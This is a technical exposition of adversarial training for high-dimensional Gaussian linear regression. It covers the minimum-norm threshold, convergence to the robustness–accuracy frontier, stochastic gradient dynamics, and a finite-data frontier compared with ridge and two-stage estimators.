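Finite samples have a sharp threshold in ε. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) proved that adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm fit when ε is positive and sufficiently small. Their proof guarantees this for ε below the smallest nonzero absolute value in the data matrix. For Gaussian data with n = 500 and p = 1000, the guarantee typically covers only ε below about 0.0000025.

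In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues found the exact threshold. Let α̂ᵢ be the rate at which the length of the minimum-norm fit changes when label yᵢ changes. Adversarial training returns the minimum-norm fit if and only if

0 < ε ≤ 1/(n · maxᵢ|α̂ᵢ|).

To see why, suppose the learner fits all labels exactly, then changes θ to miss label i by a small amount t. The interaction term adds 2ε‖θ‖t to the sum of worst-case losses. But the miss lets θ become shorter by |α̂ᵢ|t, which lowers the squared-shift term, nε²‖θ‖², by 2nε²‖θ‖|α̂ᵢ|t. The sum therefore falls only if nε|α̂ᵢ| exceeds 1. If it doesn't fall for any single label, convexity and the proof's optimality condition imply that missing several labels at once won't lower it either.

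Ridge regression has no such threshold. Missing a label by t adds t² to its loss, but allows a shorter vector, which reduces the penalty in proportion to t. For small t the reduction is larger than the added loss, so any positive ridge penalty moves the solution away from an exact fit. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two methods on Gaussian data with 60 samples and 200 inputs, repeating the experiment five times. As they reduced the budget, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold for adversarial training, but approached zero gradually for ridge regression.

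Their theorem holds for a fixed dataset, and their general bounds for Euclidean attacks do not determine whether the threshold stays above zero when n and p grow together. The lower bound is the smallest singular value of X divided by n, and the upper bound is √p times the largest singular value divided by n. In the proportional limit, the lower bound goes to zero, while the upper bound tends to (1 + √δ)/δ. For n = 500 and p = 1000, the bounds are about 0.02 and 3.4.

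For the Gaussian model we can calculate the threshold more closely. Rotating the data in the n-dimensional space of samples does not change their distribution, so the vector α̂ is equally likely to point in any direction. Its entries therefore behave like n independent Gaussian numbers of the same variance. The limit of its length follows from the same kind of averages as the risk of the minimum-norm fit, and the threshold becomes approximately

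C/M, with C = ((1 − δ)/√δ) · √((V²(1 − δ) + σ²)/(V²(1 − δ)² + σ²)),

where M is the largest absolute value among n independent standard Gaussian numbers.

The threshold goes to zero as n grows, but slowly, because M grows like √(2 ln n). For δ = 0.5 and σ = V = 1, C is 0.775, and the threshold is typically about 0.24 with 500 samples, 0.16 with 500,000 and 0.13 with 500 million. In this example, training with a budget of 0.1 on any dataset of realistic size gives exactly the minimum-norm fit, so it adds no robustness.

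The threshold disappears in the limit because it depends on the single most extreme sample. With more samples, the learner is more likely to achieve a lower loss by slightly missing at least one label than by fitting them all exactly. But missing one label among many hardly changes the coefficients. In the scalar problem, the threshold τ* is close to C/ε for small ε, so the share of samples with nonzero residuals is about the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds C/ε in absolute value. At δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, this is about one sample in 9,000.

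That probability shrinks faster than any power of ε as ε goes to zero, so the standard-risk curves for δ < 1 start out flat. With finite samples there is an exact threshold, and the flat stretch is what remains of it in the limit. The width of this stretch is roughly proportional to C, which falls from 0.775 at δ = 0.5 to 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and reaches zero at δ = 1. Therefore, when there are slightly fewer samples than parameters, which is where the minimum-norm fit is at its worst, even a small training budget moves the learner away from that fit.

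## Limits with unlimited data: whether training reaches the frontier

As δ grows, the algorithmic curves move towards the frontier. Theorem 3.5 of Javanmard and colleagues states that in the limit they reach it. Let θ_λ be the vector that minimises λ·SR + AR. For every weight λ ≥ 0 there is a training budget ε, which depends on λ, σ, V and ε_test, such that adversarial training at ε produces risks with

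SR → SR(θ_λ) and AR → AR(θ_λ),

when n and p first go to infinity with n/p → δ, and δ then goes to infinity. With enough samples per coefficient, a learner can therefore reach any point on the frontier by adjusting one number.

### The order of the two limits

After the first limit, the proportional limit, the estimate still has an error in direction. With labels divided by √p, as in the rest of this section, the least-squares estimate at δ = 100 has a component perpendicular to θ₀ of length σ/√99, or about 0.1σ. This error disappears only in the second limit, as δ → ∞.

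As stated, the theorem does not cover a ratio n/p that grows with the dimension, for example when n = p^1.5. Its conclusion still holds whenever n/p goes to infinity, at any speed, because for Gaussian inputs the average training loss differs from its expectation by an amount of order √(p/n), uniformly over all θ of bounded length. It also holds if n goes to infinity first while p stays fixed.

The theorem gives no rate in δ. In the running example (σ = V = 1, ε_test = 0.5), the lowest adversarial risk that training can reach is still 1.83 at δ = 10, compared with 1.758 on the frontier.

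### Why training passes through the whole frontier

A short argument proves the result without the scalar problem. With unlimited data, the average worst-case loss on the training sample equals its expectation, which is, apart from the factor p, the adversarial risk at test budget ε. Adversarial training at ε therefore returns the most robust vector against an adversary with budget ε, which is a copy of θ₀ with shrinkage factor s*(ε).

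The frontier for a test budget ε_test consists of the vectors sθ₀ with s between s*(ε_test) and 1. Training at ε = 0 gives s = 1, and training at ε = ε_test gives s = s*(ε_test). The adversarial risk changes continuously with ε and has only one minimiser at each ε, so s*(ε) is continuous. It therefore takes every value between s*(ε_test) and 1, so each point on the frontier comes from training at some budget between 0 and ε_test.

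The same argument works for correlated Gaussian inputs, which Theorem 3.5 does not cover. If the inputs have nonzero variance in every direction, the vector that minimises λ·SR + AR has the form (Σ + γI)⁻¹Σθ₀. Xing and colleagues found this form for the most robust vector, and training with unlimited data also returns vectors of this form. Raising ε from 0 to ε_test moves γ continuously from 0 to its value at the most robust point, so training again reaches every point on the frontier.

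Javanmard and colleagues prove the theorem by letting δ go to infinity in the scalar problem. The threshold τ* then goes to zero, so the share of training samples that the auxiliary problem fits exactly vanishes. One of the limiting equations is

α = V − m,

which means that the triangle with corners 0, θ̂ and θ₀ is flat. The estimate lies on the line from 0 to θ₀, so its only remaining error is shrinkage.

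Training with a budget above ε_test gives a model that is not on the frontier. In the example, training at 0.75 gives s = 0.20, with a standard risk of 1.65 and an adversarial risk of 1.86 at the test budget of 0.5. Both are higher than the 1.233 and 1.758 from training at 0.5. Such budgets helped with limited data, but this benefit shrinks as δ grows, and the best training budget for robustness falls to 0.50 in the limit.

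### The training budget for a chosen point

To find the right budget for a point with shrinkage factor s, take the fixed-point equation for the frontier, set λ = 0 and replace ε_test by ε. With c = √(2/π), this gives

γ = (ε² + cεA)/(1 + cε/A).

The chosen point determines γ = 1/s − 1 and A = √SR/(sV), so ε is the only unknown. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

ε² + c(A − γ/A)ε − γ = 0.

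The product of the equation's two roots is −γ, which is negative for any s strictly between 0 and 1. Exactly one root is therefore positive, and that root is the training budget.

We can check the equation at the most robust point, where the training budget must equal the test budget. In the example, this point has γ = 0.933 and A = 2.146, so the equation becomes ε² + 1.366ε − 0.933 = 0. Its positive root is 0.500, which equals the test budget. The table gives the training budgets for other points on the same frontier.

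| s | Share of inputs attacked | Training budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.944 | 9% | 0.068 |
| 0.75 | 48% | 0.281 |
| 0.739 | 50% | 0.293 |
| 0.6 | 82% | 0.427 |
| 0.517 | 100% | 0.500 |

A learner who expects an adversary with budget 0.5 to attack half of all inputs should therefore train as if an adversary with budget 0.293 attacked every input. The learner does not need to mix clean and attacked samples in training.

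When the budget is small compared with σ/V, the rule simplifies further to the test budget times the share of inputs attacked. The interaction term then accounts for most of the attack's effect and is proportional to the budget, so attacking half the inputs has about the same effect as attacking all of them at half the strength. For a test budget of 0.1 and half the inputs attacked, the rule gives 0.050 and the exact value is 0.053.

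The exact training budget depends on σ/V, which a learner would have to estimate, but the dependence is weak. When half the inputs are attacked at a budget of 0.5 and V = 1, the right training budget is 0.325 for σ = 0.5 and 0.269 for σ = 2. Reaching the most robust point doesn't require estimating σ/V, because the training budget there is ε_test.

If the chosen point is the zero vector, γ and A are infinite and the quadratic does not apply. In that case, training returns the zero vector for any training budget large enough to make it the most robust choice.

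### An error in the 2020 proof

The preprint that Javanmard and colleagues posted in February 2020 gives a different equation for matching the budget to the point:

γ = (ε² + cεA)/(1 − ε²/A²).

This equation fails the test above. It gives a training budget of 0.42 for the most robust point in the example, but training at 0.42 leads to s = 0.61 and an adversarial risk of 1.767.

The proof mistakenly treats τ* as a constant when it differentiates the scalar objective with respect to α, but τ* depends on α. This produces an extra factor of 1 + γ/A² on the right-hand side of the equation for γ. Including the dependence removes the factor and leaves the fixed-point equation with λ = 0, which agrees with the direct argument.

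Theorem 3.5 still holds, because it concerns only the existence of a suitable budget, which the direct argument proves. The error matters to someone who uses the printed formula to choose a budget.

### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Theorem 3.5 assumes that the learner finds the exact minimiser of the training loss. The one-pass stochastic gradient descent that Sabelli studies is cheaper. At each step the learner draws a fresh pair (x, y), computes the residual e = y − ⟨x, θ⟩ and the worst perturbation u, and updates

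θ ← θ + (κ/p) · sign(e)(|e| + ε‖θ‖) · (x + u).

Here κ is the learning rate, and the update is an ordinary gradient step for squared error, taken at the attacked input. Because every sample is new, the average step descends the gradient of the population adversarial risk at budget ε. The procedure therefore targets a point on the frontier directly, rather than the minimiser for a fixed training sample.

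Sabelli measures time t in units of p steps, so by time t the learner has used tp samples, or t per coefficient. The steps are random, but Sabelli proves that quantities such as the two risks follow deterministic curves as p grows. Over any fixed time interval, the largest deviation from these curves is at most a constant times p^(−a), for any a below 1/2, except with a probability that falls faster than any power of p. The starting vector must be nonzero because the loss has no gradient at zero.

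For correlated inputs, the limiting equations track the coefficients in every principal direction of the inputs. For uncorrelated inputs they reduce to two. Let L be the length of the part of θ along θ₀, let P be the squared length of the perpendicular part, and let B = 1/A be the length of θ divided by its typical clean error. Then

dL/dt = κ[(1 + cεB)(V − L) − (ε² + cε/B)L],

dP/dt = −2κDP + κ²·AR, with D = 1 + cεB + ε² + cε/B,

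where AR is the adversarial risk at budget ε. The standard risk is σ² + (V − L)² + P, and the squared length of θ is L² + P.

In the first equation, one term pulls L towards V and the other pulls it towards zero. In the second equation, only the final term, which comes from the randomness of the samples, pushes P away from zero. Each step adds a small random vector to θ. These vectors spread over all p directions, so their effect on L vanishes as p grows, but their total contribution to P does not.

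### Least squares with a changing penalty

In Sabelli's equivalence between the average update and ridge regression, the learning rate and the penalty are

rate = κ(1 + cεB), penalty = (ε² + cε/B)/(1 + cεB).

When θ is long compared with its clean error, B is large and the penalty is small, so the procedure mostly reduces clean error, at an increased rate. When θ is short, the rate is close to κ and the penalty is large.

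In the example, a learner who starts at θ₀ has B = 1, so the rate is 1.40κ and the penalty is 0.46. Ridge regression with that penalty would shrink θ₀ to 0.68θ₀, so the coefficients begin to shrink. As they do, B falls and the penalty rises. This continues until the coefficients reach 0.517θ₀, where the penalty is 0.93 and the ridge solution equals the current vector.

When training starts at 0.1θ₀, the penalty is 5.5. Even with this penalty, the ridge solution is 0.155θ₀, which is longer than the starting vector, so the coefficients grow and the penalty falls.

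The equivalence is exact for the average update but only approximate for the noise. Sabelli compares adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent on ridge regression that uses the same changing rate and penalty. The random steps of the ridge version contribute

κ²(SR + 2cε‖θ‖√SR + c²ε²‖θ‖²)

per unit of time, whereas those of adversarial training contribute κ²·AR. The two differ only in the last term, where adversarial training has ε²‖θ‖² without the factor c² = 2/π. At the most robust vector in the example, this makes the noise of the ridge version smaller by about 1.4%. Sabelli proves that over a fixed stretch of time the clean errors and lengths of the two procedures differ by at most a constant times ε²(1/2 − 1/π), provided that both quantities stay away from zero and infinity.

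### Why no constant rate gives steady descent

On average, the gradient step reduces the squared distance from θ to the most robust vector, θ*, by an amount proportional to κ. The random part of the step increases the squared distance at the rate κ²·AR. Near θ*, the gradient vanishes, so the reduction disappears, but the adversarial risk stays positive. Any constant κ is therefore too large once θ is close enough to θ*.

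In the example, the limit on the rate κ tightens quickly near θ* = 0.517θ₀. At θ₀, the distance to θ* falls for any κ below 0.31. At 0.6θ₀, it falls only for κ below 0.0085, and at θ* itself no positive κ is small enough.

Sabelli contrasts this with ordinary least squares without label noise, where any constant rate below 2 brings θ steadily closer to θ₀ if the inputs are uncorrelated. There, θ₀ fits every sample exactly, so the random steps shrink to zero as θ approaches it. An adversary keeps the steps from shrinking to zero, because even the best vector has a positive loss on attacked inputs. Label noise has the same effect, so ordinary least squares with noisy labels doesn't converge at any constant rate either.

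Sabelli also derives two ideal schedules. The Polyak step size reduces the distance to θ* as fast as possible at each moment, and exact line search does the same for the adversarial risk. At θ₀ in the example, the rates are 0.15 and 0.10 respectively, and both go to zero as θ approaches θ*. With strongly correlated inputs, line search can take much smaller steps than the Polyak rule when most of the remaining error lies in directions where the inputs vary little. A large ridge penalty reduces this difference.

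Neither schedule can be used in practice, because both depend on quantities the learner does not know, such as θ₀. The theorem also assumes a schedule fixed in advance, but in Sabelli's simulations the limiting equations also closely match training with these two schedules.

### What a positive learning rate costs

With a constant rate, θ does not settle at a single vector. Its two risks can still settle, at the values that make both limiting equations stationary:

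L = V/(1 + penalty), P = κ·AR/(2D).

The penalty, D and AR all depend on B, which depends on L and P, so this is again a fixed-point problem. Sabelli states the problem for general correlated inputs and assumes that B converges. Simulations run without label noise support this assumption. The printed fixed-point formula omits the label-noise variance, but the equations for the dynamics include it, as do the values below.

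| Learning rate κ | L | √P | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit as κ → 0 | 0.517 | 0 | 1.233 | 1.758 |
| 0.01 | 0.520 | 0.062 | 1.234 | 1.767 |
| 0.1 | 0.542 | 0.204 | 1.252 | 1.852 |
| 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.529 | 1.441 | 2.365 |

At κ = 0.1, both risks end above those of the most robust vector, the adversarial risk by about 5%. At κ = 0.5, the adversarial risk ends above 2, the value for always predicting zero.

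For small κ, the adversarial risk ends up higher than its minimum by a fraction κ/2. The perpendicular part adds P = κ·AR/(2D) to both the squared clean error and the squared length of θ, which raises the adversarial risk by about D·P = κ·AR/2. The change in L has no effect to first order, because the risk is flat at its minimum. The fraction does not depend on the budget, the noise or the signal strength. It is also the same as for ordinary least squares with noisy labels, so the adversary does not increase the relative excess risk from a constant learning rate.

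The rule applies only when the minimum is smooth, which label noise guarantees as long as the best vector is not zero. Without noise, the minimum for budgets up to 0.80 is the sharp point at θ₀. With V = 1, a budget of 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the adversarial risk then settles at 0.276 instead of 0.250, an excess of about 10%. The excess still vanishes as κ goes to zero. Sabelli shows that this limit has the same three ranges of budget that Xing and colleagues found for noiseless data.

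A smaller learning rate κ lowers the excess risk but requires more data. Near the most robust vector in the example, the remaining error in L shrinks by a factor of e for about every 1/κ samples per coefficient, which is about 10 samples at κ = 0.1 and 100 at κ = 0.01. A learner can start with a large rate and lower it slowly, so that the excess risk falls along with κ.

Raising the training budget helps very little. At κ = 0.1, training with a budget of 0.55 instead of 0.5 lowers the adversarial risk at a test budget of 0.5 from 1.852 to 1.849.

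Averaging the coefficients over a long stretch late in training works better. Sabelli describes the limit of training as the ridge solution for the final penalty, which here is (L/V)θ₀. This is accurate for the average of θ, but a single iterate also has the perpendicular part, whose direction keeps changing. Averaging many iterates cancels that part and leaves (L/V)θ₀. At κ = 0.1 this vector is 0.542θ₀, with a standard risk of 1.210 and an adversarial risk of 1.759. It lies on the frontier, slightly to the left of the most robust point.

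## Comparison with other estimators: the best tradeoff at a fixed amount of data

At a fixed sample-to-dimension ratio δ, the gap between the algorithmic curve and the unlimited-data frontier comes from both the limited data and the training method. Separating their effects requires knowing the best tradeoff that any estimator could achieve at the same δ.

### Two questions left open

In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) extended the min-max method to linear classifiers. They posed as open questions what the optimal tradeoff is at a fixed ratio of sample size to dimension, and whether some form of adversarial training achieves it for every strength of adversary.

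Most later work addresses related questions. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, computed the exact errors of adversarially trained classifiers when some groups of inputs are easier to attack than others. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, compared penalties for adversarial training and found that the best one uses the norm dual to the one that limits the attack. For Euclidean attacks, this is the ridge penalty. Both papers look for the best method within a family and do not bound the performance of all estimators. Their results also do not carry over directly to regression. Multiplying a linear classifier's coefficients by a positive constant changes neither its predicted classes nor the perturbations that flip them, whereas in regression the learner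 trades the length of θ against accuracy.

Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved a bound that covers every predictor, including nonlinear ones. For the linear model it gives

SR + AR ≥ ⅓ · max(ε_test²‖θ‖²/p, 2σ²).

With σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.67 for any θ whose norm is at most that of θ₀, while the smallest sum on the unlimited-data frontier is 2.88. The bound also does not tighten with less data, and Bahmani does not cover the finite-sample case. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) establishes a form of statistical optimality for adversarial training, but against an adversary who may change every entry of the input by a fixed amount.

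The calculation below answers the first question for Gaussian regression with Euclidean attacks. It combines the risk formulas of Javanmard and colleagues with a known result about ridge regression, and it is not a published theorem.

### Why the direction of θ₀ must be random

If θ₀ is one fixed vector, the question has a trivial answer. An "estimator" that always outputs 0.517θ₀ reaches the most robust point of the unlimited-data frontier without using any data. It does so only for that θ₀, and choosing it requires knowing θ₀.

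To rule out such lucky guesses, suppose the p coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance V². In high dimensions, θ₀ then has a nearly fixed length and a uniformly random direction. The learner may know V and σ but must estimate the direction from the data.

A bound on the average over directions also holds for the worst direction, since the worst case can't be better than the average. By symmetry, the performance of ridge regression and of adversarial training doesn't depend on the direction of θ₀, so the comparison between them holds for any fixed θ₀ of the same length. The assumption about direction matters for methods that exploit structure, such as the Lasso when most coefficients are zero. These methods can beat the bound on vectors with that structure, but not on all vectors of length V.

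### The finite-data frontier

Divide all labels by √p again. After seeing the data, a learner who knows how nature drew θ₀ can compute its posterior distribution, which is Gaussian with mean

μ = (XᵀX + p(σ²/V²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This is ridge regression with a particular penalty. Let M be the limit of ‖μ − θ₀‖², the squared error that remains. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions*, give its value in closed form, and they credit earlier work with showing that no estimator has a smaller mean squared error. *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (2023) also uses the posterior mean as its benchmark and finds its error from a self-consistent equation. For Gaussian noise, M solves

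M = V²τ²/(V² + τ²), with τ² = (σ² + M)/δ.

The first equation gives the error of the best guess at a Gaussian signal with variance V² seen through Gaussian noise with variance τ². The second gives τ², which combines the label noise with the errors in all the other coefficients; the total is divided by δ, the number of samples per coefficient. For σ = V = 1 and δ = 2, the equations reduce to M² + 2M − 1 = 0, so M = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

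Now take any estimate θ̂ that the learner computes from the data. Given the data, θ₀ is spread around μ in about p directions, and θ̂ cannot depend on where in that spread it lies. In the limit the squared distance therefore splits into two parts,

‖θ̂ − θ₀‖² = M + ‖θ̂ − μ‖²,

and the standard risk is (σ² + M) + ‖θ̂ − μ‖². This is the formula for the unlimited-data problem, with μ in place of θ₀ and σ² + M in place of σ². The adversarial risk depends only on the standard risk and the length of θ̂, so it changes in the same way. The squared length of μ tends to V² − M.

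The frontier at a fixed δ is therefore the unlimited-data frontier of another problem, with a weaker signal, of strength √(V² − M), and stronger noise, of variance σ² + M. Everything already established about the unlimited-data frontier carries over. The best estimators are the multiples tμ with t between some t* and 1, and their risks are

SR(t) = σ² + M + (1 − t)²(V² − M),

AR(t) = SR(t) + ε_test²t²(V² − M) + 2√(2/π) ε_test t√(V² − M)·√SR(t).

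In the example with δ = 2, the new signal strength is 0.765 and the new noise level is 1.189. At t = 1, the standard risk is 1.414 and the adversarial risk is 2.287. The most robust estimator has t* = 0.294, with a standard risk of 1.706 and an adversarial risk of 1.953. The table gives the two ends of the frontier for other ratios, with σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. It also gives the lowest adversarial risk that adversarial training reaches with any training budget.

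| δ | Most accurate end (SR, AR) | Most robust end (SR, AR) | Lowest AR of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.78, 2.33) | (2.00, 2.00) | 2.00 |
| 2 | (1.41, 2.29) | (1.71, 1.95) | 1.97 |
| 10 | (1.10, 2.12) | (1.35, 1.82) | 1.83 |
| unlimited | (1.00, 2.05) | (1.23, 1.76) | 1.76 |

At δ = 2, the lowest adversarial risk that adversarial training achieves is 1.969, which is 0.211 above the 1.758 possible with unlimited data. Of this gap, 0.195 comes from having limited data and 0.016 from adversarial training itself.

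Scarce data also lower the budget at which the learner does best to ignore the inputs. In the transformed problem, that budget is

ε_test = √(π/2) · √((V² − M)/(V² + σ²)).

For σ = V = 1, the attack budget above which no fitted linear predictor beats always predicting zero is 0.886 with unlimited data, 0.68 at δ = 2 samples per coefficient and 0.41 at δ = 0.5. At a budget of 0.5, beating the zero predictor requires more than about 0.79 samples per coefficient.

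The same calculation answers the second open question for this model. One ridge fit works for every adversary, because only the multiplier t depends on the test budget. The learner also doesn't need to know σ and V in advance, because the average of yᵢ² and the length of the average of yᵢxᵢ determine both in the limit.

### What adversarial training does differently

Adversarial training does not reach this frontier at any finite δ, except where the best choice is the zero vector. To see why, let θ̂ be its solution, let m be the length of θ̂ and let eᵢ be its training residuals. Setting the gradient of the training loss to zero shows that θ̂ also minimises

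Σ (yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩)² + 2εm Σ |yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩| + κ‖θ‖², with κ = (ε/m) Σ (|eᵢ| + εm),

where m and κ stay fixed at their final values. Adversarial training thus acts like ridge regression with an added absolute-error term. That term makes samples with small residuals count for more than they do under squared error.

Taheri and colleagues study exactly this kind of problem, a convex loss on the residuals plus a ridge penalty. Their equations imply that the fitted vector behaves like

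s(θ₀ + τg),

where s is a number and g is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, almost perpendicular to θ₀. The tangent of the angle between the estimate and θ₀ is therefore τ/V. If α² is the squared estimation error, then

τ² = N(σ² + α²)/δ.

The factor N depends on the loss. Let ψ(e) be the pull that a training sample exerts on the fit if its error would have been e without that sample's influence. Then

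N = E[ψ(e)²] / ((σ² + α²) · E[ψ′(e)]²).

For a Gaussian error e, integration by parts gives E[eψ(e)] = (σ² + α²)E[ψ′(e)]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that N is at least 1, with equality only if ψ(e) is proportional to e. Squared error satisfies this condition, but the absolute-error term violates it by adding a term to ψ that does not shrink with the error.

Adversarial training therefore has N > 1, and its estimation error α² is at least M. Both facts make its τ larger than that of the posterior mean. Its solution points further from θ₀, so rescaling μ to the length of that solution gives a vector with lower standard risk and lower adversarial risk.

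The loss from the absolute-error term is small. At δ = 2 with σ = V = 1, N is at most about 1.022, so the term does as much harm as losing about 2% of the samples. At the robust end of the curve, N is only 1.007, so the term can't account for the gap there. A comparison with plain ridge regression shows that the gap comes from the ridge penalty.

| Method, δ = 2, ε_test = 0.5 | Lowest SR | Lowest AR with SR at 1.5 | Lowest AR |
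|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, varying ε | 1.420 | 2.045 | 1.969 |
| Ridge regression, varying the penalty | 1.414 | 2.037 | 1.969 |
| Best ridge fit for clean inputs, then rescaled | 1.414 | 2.018 | 1.953 |

A learner can shorten the coefficients by raising the ridge penalty or by multiplying them all by a constant below 1. Multiplying keeps their direction, but raising the penalty beyond its best value for clean inputs makes the direction worse. In ridge regression τ² is (σ² + α²)/δ, so the angle is smallest when the clean error is smallest. At δ = 2 the smallest angle is 40 degrees. The angle rises to 45 degrees for least squares, which fits too much noise, and also for an extremely large penalty, where the fit points along Σ yᵢxᵢ and no longer corrects for chance correlations between the inputs. Adversarial training has an angle of about 43 degrees at ε = 1.04, the value that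 minimizes its adversarial risk.

So a learner who has already run adversarial training can improve the solution simply by scaling it down. Multiplying the solution for ε = 0.5 by 0.28 lowers its adversarial risk from 2.31 to 1.955, which is below the minimum that adversarial training alone reaches at any ε.

Always predicting zero already achieves a risk of 2.00, so the estimators are better compared by their improvement on that value than by their total risk. Adversarial training improves on it by 0.031 and the best estimator by 0.047, so adversarial training obtains about two thirds of the possible gain.

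### How far the ridge lower bound goes

Taheri and colleagues' main theorem for linear models gives a lower bound on the squared estimation error for all losses in their class and all ridge penalties. For Gaussian noise the bound equals M, and ridge regression with the best penalty attains it, so it has the lowest standard risk of the methods compared. The theorem does not cover adversarial risk, which also depends on the length of the estimate, and it does not consider rescaled estimates. The posterior argument is needed for the rest of the frontier and for other kinds of estimators.

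Their theorem also requires regularity conditions on the loss, including differentiability, which the worst-case loss lacks at zero. They suspect that some of these conditions, including this one, are unnecessary. The missing condition does not matter for adversarial training, because the posterior argument bounds its error without the regularity conditions, and the equations reproduce the solution of Javanmard and colleagues' scalar problem at ε = 0.5.

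When the noise is not Gaussian, squared error is no longer the best loss. Taheri and colleagues show that for Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, the squared error of the best ridge fit can be up to twice the lowest error of any estimator in the class they study. For any noise distribution that meets their conditions, this ratio is at most 1/(1 − δ) when δ is below 1. An absolute-error term could help with heavy-tailed noise, so its disadvantage in the comparison above comes from the Gaussian model.

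### Two-stage estimators

The rescaled ridge fit belongs to a family of methods that separate learning θ₀ from preparing for the adversary. Xing and colleagues proposed the first such method for this problem. The learner first estimates θ₀ and the input covariance Σ by any standard method, then puts these estimates into the population formula for the most robust vector, (Σ + γI)⁻¹Σθ₀, with γ also calculated from the estimates. A learner who expects θ₀ to be sparse can use the Lasso in the first stage without changing the second.

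Their consistency theorem bounds the excess adversarial risk, for all budgets at once, by a constant times

‖θ̂₀ − θ₀‖‖θ₀‖ + ‖θ₀‖²√‖Σ̂ − Σ‖,

where hats mark the estimates and the size of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a unit vector. With least squares and the sample covariance, the excess vanishes relative to the scale of the labels if (p log n)/n goes to zero. Under the same condition, the expected squared distance from the most robust vector is of order (‖θ₀‖² + σ²)p/n when the inputs have bounded variances. Xing and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no estimator improves on this rate for unstructured coefficients.

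The lower bound stays positive even without label noise. Least squares then recovers θ₀ exactly, but the most robust vector also depends on the covariance, which the learner must still estimate. Adding n₁ unlabelled inputs helps with this estimate and replaces n with n + n₁ in the part of the bound that comes from the covariance.

Dohmatob and Scetbon extended the two-stage idea to attacks measured in any norm. Their second stage minimises the simpler expression

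(‖θ − θ̂₀‖ + ε_test‖θ‖)²,

written here for uncorrelated inputs and Euclidean attacks. They prove that the result has an adversarial risk of at most 1.1124 times the minimum, plus a term of order e₁² + e₂², where e₁ is the error in θ₀ and e₂ the error in the covariance. Like Xing and colleagues, they measure errors against the noiseless target.

In this special case, moving θ from θ̂₀ towards zero adds to the first length and subtracts ε_test times as much from the second, so the second stage keeps θ̂₀ if the budget is below 1 and returns zero if it is above 1. The constant 1.1124 is exactly the ratio of the method's risk to the minimum risk with unlimited data at a budget of 1, where halving θ₀ would lower the risk from V² to 0.899V². The ratio can be higher if the adversary sees noisy labels. For σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the method keeps θ₀ and has an adversarial risk of 2.05, about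 17% above the minimum.

Dohmatob and Scetbon show that even ordinary gradient descent is enough when data is unlimited and the inputs are uncorrelated. Started at zero, it reaches (1 − e^(−t))θ₀ after training time t. It therefore passes through every shrunken copy of θ₀, and stopping it at the right time gives the most robust one exactly.

### Why consistency is not enough at a fixed ratio

Under these guarantees, the second stage works if the first stage's estimates are close to the truth. The theorems still hold in the proportional limit, but their error terms are no longer small because the first-stage estimates never get close enough. The squared error in θ₀ tends to σ²/(δ − 1) for least squares and to M for the best ridge fit, and neither goes to zero while δ stays fixed. For inputs whose true covariance is the identity, the error of the sample covariance tends to 1/δ + 2/√δ, which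 is 1.9 at δ = 2 and still 0.21 at δ = 100.

A simulation by Xing and colleagues illustrates this with 50 coefficients and 300 samples, or δ = 6. With a budget of 0.5, the lowest possible adversarial risk was 0.25. The two-stage method with least squares averaged 0.85, even though it used the true covariance. For uncorrelated inputs, the limiting formulas predict a similar value, 0.89. Using the Lasso in the first stage lowered the average to 0.63. In a second experiment, with 200 samples and 300 coefficients, of which only 10 were nonzero, the Lasso lowered the average from 6.11 to 0.75. A learner can therefore gain a lot from sparsity, which the random-direction model rules out.

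The second stage is also systematically wrong at fixed δ because it uses the estimate as if it were θ₀. Suppose a learner with δ = 2 and σ = V = 1 starts from least squares and knows σ. The least-squares vector has length 1.41, so the learner applies the population formula as if the signal were strong. The formula also includes label noise as the only source of clean error. For a budget of 0.5, it multiplies the vector by 0.64, which gives an adversarial risk of 2.64. The best multiplier is 0.11, which gives a risk of 1.98.

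*Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2023) comes closest to a published answer at fixed δ. Its two-stage method first fits a ridge regression, then uses that fit to label an unlimited supply of new inputs, adds noise of the known variance to the labels, and runs adversarial training on the generated data. For uncorrelated inputs, the second stage multiplies the ridge fit by the shrinkage factor from the population formula. Xing derives the exact limits of its error and length for every ratio of samples to dimension.

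In simulations with 100 labelled samples, σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.3, Xing compared the two-stage method, without a ridge penalty, to adversarial training on the labelled samples alone. It did better when the number of coefficients was large relative to the number of samples. With the ridge penalty that gives the posterior mean, it would do better still. At δ = 2 and a budget of 0.5, this version would multiply μ by 0.393, giving risks of (1.630, 1.959). This point lies on the finite-data frontier, but not at its most robust end, where the multiplier is 0.294.

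Xing also found that the best penalty for the first stage differs from the one that works best for clean inputs. With 50 samples, 200 coefficients, V = 1 and σ = 0.1, the best first-stage penalty was close to zero without an attack, about 1 for an attack budget of 0.3 and about 3 for a budget of 0.5. For a budget of 0.7, it was beyond the plotted range. Xing conjectures that the second stage changes the relative importance of bias and variance.

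The finite-data frontier suggests a more specific explanation. The second stage shrinks too little because it uses σ² = 0.01 as the variance of the clean errors, when the true variance is σ² + M = 0.76. A larger ridge penalty partly corrects this but worsens the estimate's direction. The frontier also explains the extreme result at 0.7. In this setting the zero vector is the most robust choice for every budget above 0.62, and ridge regression approaches zero only as its penalty grows without limit.

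Replacing σ² with σ² + M in the second stage makes the clean-optimal penalty right for every budget, and the two-stage method then reaches every point of the finite-data frontier.

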